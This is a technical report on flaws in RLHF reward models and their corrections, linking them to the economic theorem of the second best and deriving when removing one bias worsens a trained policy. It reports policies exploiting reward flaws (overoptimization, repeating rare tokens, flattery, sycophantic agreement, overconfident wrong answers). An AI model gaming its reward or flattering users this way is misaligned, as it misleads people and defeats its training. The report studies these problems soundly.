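# When correcting one reward model flaw makes the trained policy worse

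## Reward models, their common flaws and the usual corrections

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people compare answers. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which predicts those comparisons by giving each answer a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The scores only approximate an answer's quality, and they are usually wrong in several ways at once. Developers tend to correct these flaws one at a time, as they notice them.

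A correction can do exactly what its developer intended and still leave the language model worse off. Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot rambles, and takes away a little reward for every extra word. The answers get shorter, but the chatbot also states them more confidently, and more of them are wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this combination in a small language model under a length penalty. According to the theorem of the second best, a general result in economics, when several things are wrong and some of them must stay wrong, fixing one of the others can make matters worse.

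At least three mechanisms could produce that outcome, and they call for different remedies. The flaw the developer removed may have been cancelling out another, which is now exposed (offsetting errors). Long answers may have been better on average, in which case the penalty removed real information about quality. Or the penalty may have changed how strongly training optimizes the reward as a whole, which can do harm whichever feature the developer meant to correct. Telling these apart takes a little mathematics.

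### From comparisons to scores

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers usually build it out of a language model, adding a small layer that turns the model's last internal state into a score. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human rater picked. The Bradley-Terry model links the picks to the scores. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, then

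$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the raters' picks as well as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response the rater chose. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

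A reward model's predicted comparisons depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted comparison, so the data cannot determine the overall level of the scores.

The loss also doesn't account for why a rater picked one response over the other. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, in favor of the longer answer. A reward model that fits the data well will therefore reward length as though it were quality.

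### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is called the policy: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. Training starts from a reference policy, the model as it stood before any reward training, and most RLHF systems charge the policy for moving away from it. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$, the policy $\pi$ should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

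The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when the policy assigns probability to responses that the reference policy would almost never produce. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. According to Lambert, the penalty is still the most popular safeguard of its kind in 2026.

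This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of the proof. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Training only approximates this optimum, but comes close if it runs long enough on a flexible enough model.

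A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference policy gives a short answer with probability 0.8 and a long one with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. At β = 1, the long answer's weight is $0.2 \times e$, or 0.54, which normalizes to a probability of 40%. With the same scores, its probability rises to 65% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.25.

If β stays at 1 and the scores double to 0 and 2, the long answer again comes out at 65%, because the solution depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$. Doubling the reward is therefore the same as halving β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) also notes that β can be absorbed into the reward. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies. A correction that stretches or shrinks the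 scores also changes the strength of the optimization, even if β stays the same.

The same formula indicates which behaviors will spread. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied a behavior that a response either shows or does not, such as endorsing a user's false belief. Let $p$ be its frequency under the reference policy and $d$ the difference in average score between responses with it and responses without it. When β is large, training changes the frequency by roughly $p(1-p)\,d/\beta$. With $p$ at one half, $d$ at 0.2 and β at 1, the behavior goes from 50% of responses to about 55%. If the reference policy almost never shows the behavior, the change is small because $p(1-p)$ is close to zero. As β falls, $d$ stops being a reliable predictor of the change, because a few very high-scoring responses dominate the exponential weights. Shapira and colleagues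 construct a case in which this reverses the direction of the change.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model and needs no further training of the policy. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest. Increasing n has much the same effect as decreasing β. Researchers often use best-of-n as a low-compute substitute for a training run, but it differs in two ways that matter for judging corrections. First, only the order of the n scores counts, so a correction that doubles every score affects KL-penalized training but not best-of-n. Second, best-of-n stays much closer to the reference policy than reinforcement learning does, as Lambert notes, so it may not reveal a flaw that appears only far from that policy.

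Strong enough optimization by either method usually leads to overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then falls. This differs from overfitting because the policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones. Quality falls because the score was never quite the right target.

### The flaws

Length bias is the flaw with the longest record. Raters tend to pick longer responses, and Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models have done the same from the first uses of RLHF on language models to the present. But the bias can also favor shorter responses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, about 170 words on average, and then with a padded version of the correct answer, about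 480 words long. A reward model without a length bias would pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer ones did worse, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected. A developer who adds a length penalty out of habit may therefore worsen an existing bias against long answers.

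Length is also not purely a flaw. Longer answers often contain more information, and part of the link between length and reward reflects that.

Agreement with the user is a similar mixture. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could rank correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The researchers could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. The reward models seem to represent the two kinds of agreement in much the same way.

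Reward models also give higher scores to a confident tone. In the same tests, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This flaw probably comes from the human raters. Casper and colleagues describe how models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and how people then rate them more highly.

Formatting is harder to separate from length, and tests often combine them. Lamparth and colleagues point to RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests reward models on pairs of responses where either the better or the worse one has the more attractive style (length and text formatting). Its top-ranked reward model chose correctly 89% of the time when the better response had the more attractive style, but 46.6% of the time, which is below chance, when the worse response did.

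Correcting these features one by one is risky because they are correlated. Models can write longer replies when they are unsure, because they hedge and qualify. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed eight language models' replies to people whom other readers had judged at fault in a dispute, and found that replies endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty could therefore unintentionally favor replies that are confident or that agree with the user. The link between agreement and length is only a correlation, and its size would differ on other kinds of prompts.

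Raters get tired, rush, or cut corners because they are paid per example, so some labels are reversed at random. If this happens to one comparison in ten, a true score gap of 1 appears as 0.78 in the data, and a gap of 3 appears as 1.83. The responses stay in the same order, but their scores move closer together, most of all where the difference in quality was clearest. Because shrinking the reward scale is equivalent to raising β, this acts much like a stronger KL penalty and keeps the policy closer to its starting point. Casper and colleagues warn that raters can also share the same mistakes, and the reward model learns a shared mistake as if it were a preference.

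Finally, scores become unreliable on unfamiliar responses. The comparisons cover text that earlier models wrote, but training moves the policy toward text that scores well, some of which no rater saw. The reward model's errors on such text may not resemble any human habit. Lambert gives the example of policies that repeat rare tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) because the reward model's training accidentally gave those tokens a high score.

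### The corrections

The most direct correction targets a single feature. A penalty subtracts a fixed multiple of that feature, such as the number of words, from the reward model's score, and the policy trains on the result. The score the policy trains on, including any adjustments, is called the proxy reward. A projection instead changes the reward model's internal states. Fein and colleagues average these states over wordy answers and over concise ones, take the difference between the two averages as the direction of "length", and remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score.

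Noise-robust losses correct for random label errors by assuming during fitting that some share of the labels, perhaps 10%, are reversed, so the reward model does not have to fit every odd label. If the assumption is right, the reward gaps that the errors had shrunk widen again. Wider gaps also strengthen the optimization at any given β, so the reward model's remaining flaws affect the policy more.

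Developers usually handle unfamiliar responses with pessimism, which means lowering the reward of any response whose score is uncertain. This discourages the policy from producing responses that the reward model can't score reliably. To measure uncertainty, developers commonly train an ensemble of several reward models and check how much their scores differ. They then use the lowest score, or the average minus some multiple of the spread, as the reward.

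None of these corrections addresses every flaw. A length penalty does not change the reward for confidence. A noise-robust loss designed for randomly flipped labels cannot detect a bias that most raters share, and if all the members of an ensemble overrate long answers, comparing their scores will not reveal the error.

### What counts as worse

True reward is how good a response really is. A correction makes the trained policy worse if the policy's responses have a lower average true reward than they would have had after the same training without the correction, from the same reference policy and at the same β. The policies trained with and without the correction may both still be better than the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to happen. In bias substitution, another unwanted feature shifts and true reward fails to improve. In overcorrection, true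 reward falls without such a shift, for instance because the correction removed useful signal.

Developers normally measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it scores the better response higher on a fixed set of responses collected in advance. This takes little compute, but it is only loosely related to what happens in training. In 2024, Ivison and colleagues trained one starting model against four reward models. The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy (79.8) produced the policy with the lowest average results, and one that scored 73.6 produced the policy with the highest. The policies' averages were only 1.2 points apart and came from single runs, so this is weak evidence alone. In 2025, Wen and colleagues compared ten reward models more systematically, fitting them to data with increasing amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the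 quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A reward model can also improve with little change in accuracy. In a 2023 experiment by Shen and colleagues, extra training changed a reward model's accuracy by no more than one point, yet human raters found the resulting policy clearly more useful.

True reward can't be measured directly, so experiments use substitutes, such as the share of factual questions answered correctly, the verdicts of human or AI judges, or a second reward model treated as ground truth. A judge with the same bias toward confident answers as the reward model will rate a more confident policy as better, even if it is less accurate.

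## The economic theorem of the second best

Economists study partial correction in economic models where they can calculate the true objective, so they can use simple arithmetic to check whether a correction did harm. Nobody can calculate the true objective for a language model's answers.

### A polluting monopoly

Suppose only one firm sells a certain good. If it makes $Q$ units, it can sell them at a price of $P = 12 - Q$. Each unit costs the firm 2 to make and does 6 worth of pollution damage to people outside the trade. Welfare is what the units are worth to their buyers, minus the production cost and the damage:

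$$W(Q) = \left(12Q - \tfrac{1}{2}Q^2\right) - 2Q - 6Q = 4Q - \tfrac{1}{2}Q^2.$$

Welfare is highest at 4 units, where the last unit is worth 8 to its buyer and costs society 8. The firm ignores the damage and maximizes its profit, $(10 - Q)Q$, by making 5 units. If a regulator lets in competitors, they expand output until the price falls to the private cost of 2. Alternatively, the government could put a tax of 6 on each unit, the full amount of the damage.

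| | Units | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no tax | 5 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Competition, no tax | 10 | 2 | −10 |
| Monopoly, tax of 6 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Competition, tax of 6 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Making either correction alone lowers welfare, but making both produces the optimum. Monopoly power reduces output and untaxed pollution increases it, so with both present the firm makes only one unit too many. If the government can't end the monopoly, the best tax is 2 rather than 6, because a monopolist with a private cost of 4 makes the optimal 4 units.

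### The theorem and its proof

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the general result in 1956, in *The General Theory of Second Best*. The paper concerns the "Paretian conditions", equations that hold when no change could help one person without hurting another. If something prevents one of them from holding, they wrote, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable." Vilfredo Pareto and Paul Samuelson had made the same observation earlier, but Lipsey (2007) recalls in *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* that economists kept rediscovering it in separate fields without noticing how general it was.

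Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, reconstructs the proof and points out that its mathematics isn't specific to economics. The problem is to choose $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to maximize $F(x_1, \dots, x_n)$ subject to $G(x_1, \dots, x_n) = 0$. In the economic version the $x_i$ are quantities of goods, $F$ is welfare, and $G$ describes which combinations the economy can produce. Write $F_i$ and $G_i$ for the partial derivatives with respect to $x_i$. At the maximum there is a number λ such that $F_i = \lambda G_i$ for every good. Dividing by the same equation for good $n$ removes λ:

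$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n}.$$

The left side is how much of good $n$ consumers would give up for a little more of good $i$. The right side is how much of good $n$ the economy has to give up to produce that extra amount. When these equations hold for every good, the allocation is the first best.

Now suppose that a monopoly or a fixed tax keeps the condition for good 1 from holding, so that

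$$\frac{F_1}{F_n} = k\,\frac{G_1}{G_n}, \qquad k \neq 1.$$

This is a second constraint, with its own multiplier μ. The conditions for a maximum become $F_i = \lambda' G_i + \mu H_i$, where λ′ is the new value of the first multiplier and $H_i$ is the derivative of $F_1/F_n - k\,G_1/G_n$ with respect to $x_i$. In other words, $H_i$ measures how much a little more of good $i$ relaxes or tightens the new constraint. Dividing as before gives

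$$\frac{F_i}{F_n} = \frac{G_i}{G_n} \cdot \frac{1 + \mu H_i / (\lambda' G_i)}{1 + \mu H_n / (\lambda' G_n)}.$$

The old condition still holds only if the last fraction equals 1. Since the new constraint rules out the first best, μ is generally not zero, so the fraction equals 1 only if $H_i/G_i = H_n/G_n$. These ratios are equal only by coincidence or because the problem has some special structure. The best allocation now has to balance the direct value of a change in good $i$ against its indirect effect through the distortion.

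Three goods are enough to show this. Suppose an economy can make 3 units in total, in any mix of X, Y and Z, and welfare is the product of the three quantities. The first best is one unit of each, with a welfare of 1. Then a tax that nobody can remove doubles the price of Y. The government returns the revenue to consumers, so the tax does harm only by distorting what they buy. They now buy half as much Y as X. If Z remains untaxed, as the first-best rule requires, consumers buy 1.2 units of X, 0.6 of Y and 1.2 of Z, and welfare is 0.864. A tax of one third on Z changes these quantities to 1.33, 0.67 and 1, and raises welfare to 0.889. The tax on Y had shifted consumption toward X and Z, and the tax on Z shifts some of it back to Y.

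The best adjustment can be smaller than the original distortion, larger than it, or in the opposite direction. In Lipsey and Lancaster's example, a country makes X and imports Y and Z, with a fixed tariff on Z. If Y is a substitute for both other goods, the best tariff on Y lies between zero and the tariff on Z. If people consume Y together with X, the best tariff on Y is higher than the one on Z. If they consume Y together with Z, the government should subsidize Y.

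### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that satisfying one more first-best condition can do harm, not that it usually does. In the three-good economy, with Y still taxed at 100%, removing a 50% tax on Z lowers welfare from 0.885 to 0.864, while removing a 100% tax on Z raises it from 0.844 to 0.864. The break-even tax on Z is about 80%.

The polluting monopoly also has a break-even point, at a damage of 2.5 per unit. If each unit does damage of $h$ instead of 6, competition without a pollution tax changes welfare by $12.5 - 5h$, which is a gain when $h$ is below 2.5. When $h$ is 4, a regulator who gets the firm to make 6 units instead of 5 raises welfare from 17.5 to 18, but full competition would lower it to 10. Weakening the monopoly is then the right direction for reform, but it does harm if output rises above 7 units.

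Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, calculated break-even points for a similar economy with a different welfare function. With a 10% tax on Y, removing any tax on Z of up to 9.6% lowered welfare. With a 100% tax on Y, the limit was 61%. Lipsey concluded that applying first-best rules one at a time can be "seriously harmful", but these limits don't measure how much harm removal does. In the three-good economy above, removing the 50% tax on Z is equivalent to losing about 0.8% of every good. The loss is far larger in the polluting monopoly example because the correction removes a large restraint on an equally large problem.

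A shortfall from the ideal creates a second-best problem only if it breaks one of the conditions for the optimum. If the three-good economy could make only 2 units, people would have less of everything, but equal quantities would still be best. For this reason, Lipsey doesn't count ordinary budget and resource limits as distortions. Wiens criticizes political theorists for assuming that the theorem applies to any obstacle to an ideal.

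Within that limit, the theorem is very general. Lipsey and Lancaster noted that it covers all maximization problems, and Wiens mentions optimizing algorithms as a possible application. It can therefore also apply to the score that a language model is trained to maximize.

### When piecemeal reform works

Economists have since looked for conditions under which correcting one distortion at a time is safe. Davis and Whinston (1962), in *Welfare Economics and the Theory of Second Best*, studied separability, which roughly means that parts of the economy don't interact. In the algebra above, $H_i$ is zero for any good whose quantity has no effect on the distorted ratio, and the old condition still holds between two such goods. If the three-good economy had a fourth good, W, consumers should still get equal amounts of Z and W, however heavily the government taxed Y. Only their balance with the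 other goods would have to change. Lipsey accepts the reasoning but knows of few, if any, cases where anyone has demonstrated separability in a real economy.

Another approach is to reduce all distortions together. Foster and Sonnenschein (1970), in *Price Distortion and Economic Welfare*, studied an economy with a single consumer. *Comment on The Welfare Loss from Price Distortion* (Bergstrom, 1996) summarizes their result as showing that shrinking every price distortion in the same proportion raises welfare under fairly general conditions. Foster and Sonnenschein were more guarded. They looked for conditions under which the taxes and subsidies determine what the consumer ends up with, and found them stringent.

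Another rule is to reduce the largest distortion first. Hatta (1977), in *A Recommendation for a Better Tariff Structure*, proved that a small country gains by lowering its highest tariff to the second highest if tariffs are its only distortions and three other conditions hold. There must be no inferior goods (goods people buy less of as they get richer). The good with the highest tariff must be a substitute for all other goods, in both consumption and production. The same must be true of goods the country doesn't trade.

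In the three-good economy, where all goods are substitutes, both rules work and removing the smaller tax does not:

| Reform | Tax on Y | Tax on Z | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0.885 |
| Remove the smaller tax | 100% | 0 | 0.864 |
| Lower the larger tax to match | 50% | 50% | 0.945 |
| Halve both taxes | 50% | 25% | 0.959 |
| Remove both taxes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Proportional reform also helps with the polluting monopoly. The firm charges 5 more per unit than its private cost, and each unit causes 6 in untaxed pollution damage. If a regulator caps the markup at 2.5 and imposes a tax of 3 per unit, half the damage, the price is 7.5, the firm sells 4.5 units, and welfare rises from 7.5 to 7.875.

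Lipsey objects that applying these rules requires too much knowledge. Lowering the highest tariff can make things worse if people consume the taxed good together with the untaxed home good, because the best tariff on that good is then higher than the others. Reducing all distortions in proportion requires a common scale, and it isn't clear what an equal reduction in a tax, a monopoly and a shortage of information would be. The proofs also usually consider only one kind of distortion.

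The economist Arnold Harberger suggested in 1971 that the problem is smaller than it looks. A small reform has side effects on welfare only in activities that it affects and that are already distorted, and Harberger thought these were few. Lipsey estimated that close to 100% of activities are distorted, and knew of no evidence that a typical policy affects only a few of them. The number of activities that meet both conditions depends on the case, but checking for both still narrows the search for side effects.

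### Keeping to simple rules under ignorance

Yew-Kwang Ng accepted the theorem but argued that policymakers who know very little should follow first-best rules anyway. In *Towards a Theory of Third-Best* (1977), Ng considers a policymaker who knows that distortions elsewhere have shifted the best setting of a tax but does not know in which direction, a condition Ng calls informational poverty.

Suppose the first-best tax is zero, the best setting is now equally likely to be 2 or −2, and the loss is the squared distance from it. At zero the loss is 4 either way. Moving the tax to 1 reduces the loss to 1 if the best setting is 2 and raises it to 9 if it is −2, which averages 5. The policymaker should therefore stay at zero. The argument assumes concavity, meaning that each further step away from the best setting adds more loss than the last.

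Lipsey replied in *Generality Versus Context Specificity* (2017) that real policymakers don't start at the first-best setting. If the tax is now 5 and nobody knows whether it should go up or down, he argued, the same arithmetic favors leaving it at 5, so Ng's reasoning supports keeping the current policy.

Which of them is right depends on where the range of possible best settings is centered. If the best setting is equally likely to be 2 or −2, moving the tax from 5 to zero reduces the average loss from 29 to 4. If the best setting is equally likely to be 3 or 7, the same move raises the average loss from 4 to 29. Someone who wants to move to the first-best setting therefore needs a reason other than ignorance to think that the optimum is probably closer to it than to the current setting.

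Lipsey also rejected concavity as a general assumption. Under concavity, the damage from a tax keeps accelerating, so a high enough tax on peanuts could destroy the welfare of a whole society. People would actually stop buying peanuts, and the damage would level off. This objection matters little for moderate taxes. In Lipsey's calculations with a 10% tax on Y, the best tax on Z was 4.6%, and the curve stayed concave until the tax on Z reached about 94%.

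In *Concluding Comments to the Debate* (2017), Lipsey and Ng agree that both theories are formally correct. Lipsey would apply Ng's rule only where a first-best rule is already in force, but Ng would apply it regardless.

### The charge of paralysis

Some critics took the theorem to mean that governments should change nothing until they have solved for the best policy across the whole economy. Since no one can do that, the theory looked useless. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, argues that the theory suits blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues. Davis and Whinston, in *Piecemeal Policy in the Theory of Second Best* (1967), attribute some of the confusion to models in which the policymaker is benevolent and knows everything.

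Lipsey answered the charge in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules* (2017). As Lipsey and Lancaster understood it, the theorem is purely negative. It gives a reason not to use first-best conditions as a guide when some of them can't hold, but it doesn't provide another way to decide. Lipsey would tax a factory whose smoke does net harm, even without working out every effect on the rest of the economy, because the direction of the improvement is known. The theorem only rules out scientific certainty that the tax will do more good than harm.

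Other critics made the opposite complaint, that the theorem could justify almost any government intervention. Lipsey replied in 2007 that people misuse first-best rules too. For example, advisers may tell a developing country to end its "distorting" sugar subsidies, after which subsidized American sugar destroys the local industry and its workers stay unemployed. Lipsey still favors competitive markets by default, because of their practical record rather than any proof that they are optimal, and wants good reasons for departing from them.

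Lipsey thinks much useful policy work has a narrower aim than improving the welfare of a whole society, such as cutting emissions by a given amount at the lowest cost. With an aim like this, advisers can estimate the most obvious side effects and test their predictions about competing policies against measured results.

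## A calculation of when removing one bias does harm

The theorem of the second best shows that correcting one flaw can do harm. Whether it does depends on how large the flaws are and how they interact, and a small mathematical model of reward training gives an exact condition for when it does. The derivation is original to this report and uses only the earlier formula for the optimal policy.

### The loss from several errors

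Let the vector $y$ hold a few measured features of a response, such as its length and how confident it sounds, each with its average under the reference policy subtracted. Suppose that under the reference policy $y$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so $\Sigma_{11}$ is the variance of feature 1 and $\Sigma_{12}$ is its covariance with feature 2. Suppose also that both rewards are linear in $y$. The true reward is $t^\top y$ and the proxy reward is $c^\top y$, where $t$ and $c$ list the points given per unit of each feature.

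The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$, so its density is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\, y^\top \Sigma^{-1} y + c^\top y/\beta\right).$$

Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a mean of $\Sigma c/\beta$. The average of feature 1 therefore moves by $(\Sigma_{11}c_1 + \Sigma_{12}c_2 + \dots)/\beta$, so rewarding one feature also shifts the average of every other feature correlated with it.

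For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the KL divergence depends only on the distance between their means. Here it comes to $c^\top \Sigma c/(2\beta^2)$. The policy's average true reward minus β times this divergence is

$$V(c) = \frac{t^\top \Sigma c}{\beta} - \frac{c^\top \Sigma c}{2\beta}.$$

$V$ is the training objective with the true reward in place of the proxy, and it is highest when $c = t$. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) uses the same KL-penalized benchmark to measure how far a learned policy falls short. Now write the proxy's errors as $e = c - t$. Substituting $c = t + e$ cancels every term that mixes $t$ with $e$, and the shortfall is

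$$V(t) - V(t+e) = \frac{e^\top \Sigma e}{2\beta}.$$

The numerator is the variance, across the reference policy's responses, of the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. If two errors tend to push a response's score in opposite directions, this variance is smaller than the sum of their separate variances. If they offset each other strongly enough, the variance is smaller than it would be with either error alone.

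### The harm condition

Deleting the error on feature 1 removes every term that contains $e_1$. The loss rises, and the correction does harm, exactly when

$$e_1^2\,\Sigma_{11} + 2e_1 \sum_{j \neq 1} \Sigma_{1j}\,e_j < 0.$$

The square is the damage the error does by itself, which is always positive. The sum measures how the error interacts with the remaining errors. It can be negative in two ways. The reward model may over-reward two features that rarely occur together, or it may over-reward one feature and under-reward another that usually accompanies it. β does not appear in the condition and affects only the size of the harm.

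If the features are uncorrelated, the sum is zero and correcting any one bias helps. This corresponds to the separable economies that Davis and Whinston studied. If two over-rewarded features are positively correlated, correcting one of them helps by more than the square of its bias, because the policy then also produces less of the other.

Shrinking all the errors in proportion always reduces the loss, as Foster and Sonnenschein found for taxes. If every error shrinks to a fraction $s$ of its old size, the loss falls to $s^2$ of its old value, so halving every error removes three quarters of the loss. However, a developer would have to find every error first. Raising β does not have the same effect, because it weakens the deserved rewards as much as the undeserved ones.

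### Length and confidence

Suppose a reward model adds one undeserved point for each standard deviation of length and another for each standard deviation of confidence. Let β and both variances equal 1. Suppose also that longer answers hedge more, so the correlation between length and confidence is −0.8. This correlation is a made-up value for illustration.

If the developer keeps a length error of $L$ and leaves the confidence error unchanged, the loss is $(L^2 - 1.6L + 1)/2$. The table also lists how many standard deviations the errors move average length and confidence.

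| Length error | Confidence error | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With both errors, the reward for confidence pushes answers to be shorter and the reward for length pushes them to be longer, so the policy's answers end up close to the right length and confidence. Removing the length error makes the answers much too short and much too confident, which raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.5.

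The best length error to keep is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.18. At that value, the average length equals what the true reward would produce. In general, the best setting for one error, with the others fixed, gives that feature the same average as the true reward would. A developer who adjusts a length penalty until the trained policy's answers have the right length would therefore do better here than one who removes all trace of length from the reward model, though it is hard to know what the right length is.

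If the length error were above 1.6, deleting it would reduce the loss even though the confidence error remains. More generally, with unit variances, a correlation of ρ and two positive errors, deleting $e_1$ does harm when $e_1 < -2\rho e_2$. Correcting the smaller error is therefore riskier than correcting the larger one. When the two errors are equal, correcting either does harm only if the correlation is below −0.5.

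When only two features are involved, a weak correlation between them limits the harm from correcting one. The correction raises the loss by at most $\rho^2$ times the loss that remains afterward, which is 64% for a correlation of −0.8 and 9% for −0.3. But the effects of several weak correlations can add up. Suppose length has a correlation of −0.3 with each of four other features that are uncorrelated with one another, and the reward model over-rewards all five by one point. Removing the length error then raises the loss from 1.3 to 2, though it would lower the loss if there were only one other feature.

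Published measurements support the signs in the example better than the size of the correlation. Besides the link between hedging and length mentioned earlier, Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that reward models score otherwise identical responses higher when they state a higher numerical confidence. For agreement with the user, even the sign depends on the measure. In the dataset by Cheng and colleagues discussed earlier, replies about personal disputes were shorter when they endorsed the user. But when the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the user had no reliable link to reply length. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which training a policy to exploit either long-windedness or flattery increased the other too. If agreement and length rise together in this way, a length penalty reduces both.

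### What happens to plain true reward

The loss above penalizes movement away from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues analyze a very similar linear-Gaussian model but judge the policy only by its average true reward, the same measure used to define "worse" at the start. Their model has three features, which can stand for length, confidence and real quality. The true reward is $w$ times quality. The proxy adds $a$ times length and $b$ times confidence. All variances are 1. Length has a correlation of ρ with confidence and $\sigma_{13}$ with quality, and confidence is uncorrelated with quality.

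Deleting the length term lowers the first proxy coefficient by $a$. Since the policy's mean is $\Sigma c/\beta$, the averages change by

$$\text{confidence: } -\frac{\rho a}{\beta}, \qquad\qquad \text{true reward: } -\frac{\sigma_{13}\,a\,w}{\beta}.$$

With ρ at −0.8 and $a$ and β at 1, confidence rises by 0.8, as in the table. But the formula for true reward doesn't contain $b$, the remaining bias. If longer answers are better on average, deleting the length term lowers true reward by the same amount whether or not the reward model over-rewards confidence. The harm comes from removing a feature correlated with quality and would occur even if the reward model had no other flaw, so it isn't a second-best interaction in the strict sense.

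The two criteria depend on different quantities. With errors $(a, b, 0)$, the KL-penalized loss is $(a^2 + 2\rho ab + b^2)/(2\beta)$, which depends on the remaining bias but not on $\sigma_{13}$. In the length and confidence example, if length is uncorrelated with quality and $w = 1$, the average true reward is 1 both before and after the correction, but the KL divergence rises from 0.7 to 1. The loss rises from 0.2 to 0.5 entirely because of this extra divergence, which adds no true reward. If the KL penalty is only a safeguard against text that the reward model can't score reliably, the extra divergence is more a risk than a harm, and the correction is neutral when measured by true reward alone.

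However, the correction does lower true reward if the developer holds the KL divergence fixed instead of β. To bring the KL divergence back to 0.7 after deleting the length error, the developer has to raise β to about 1.2, and the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.84. In this model, the true reward at a given KL divergence is proportional to the correlation between the proxy and the true reward across the reference policy's responses. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the same correlation to define a reasonable proxy, such as average traffic speed for commute times. Deleting the length error lowers this correlation from 0.85 to 0.71. If the reward model had not over-rewarded confidence, the same deletion would have raised the correlation from 0.71 to 1. Whether the correction helps therefore depends on the remaining flaw, as in the theorem.

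Correcting one of two offsetting errors can also lower true reward at a fixed β if the true reward is curved. Suppose the reference policy's average length and confidence are ideal, and true reward falls by half the squared distance from each ideal. Before the correction, shifts of 0.2 in both length and confidence lower true reward by 0.04. Afterwards, shifts of −0.8 in length and 1 in confidence lower it by 0.82, while average quality stays the same. A curved reward probably fits real answers better than one that doesn't depend on confidence at all, because a little more confidence does no damage, but a lot of it means stating guesses as facts.

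### Telling the causes of harm apart

Comparing plain true reward at a fixed β also favors whichever proxy moves the policy further. Suppose length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. With both errors in place, the average true reward is 1.3. A perfect reward model at the same β achieves only 1, so even correcting everything appears to do harm. The flawed proxy achieves more because it moves the policy further, to a KL divergence of 1 instead of 0.5. If the developer lowers β until the perfect reward model also reaches a KL divergence of 1, its average true reward rises to 1.41.

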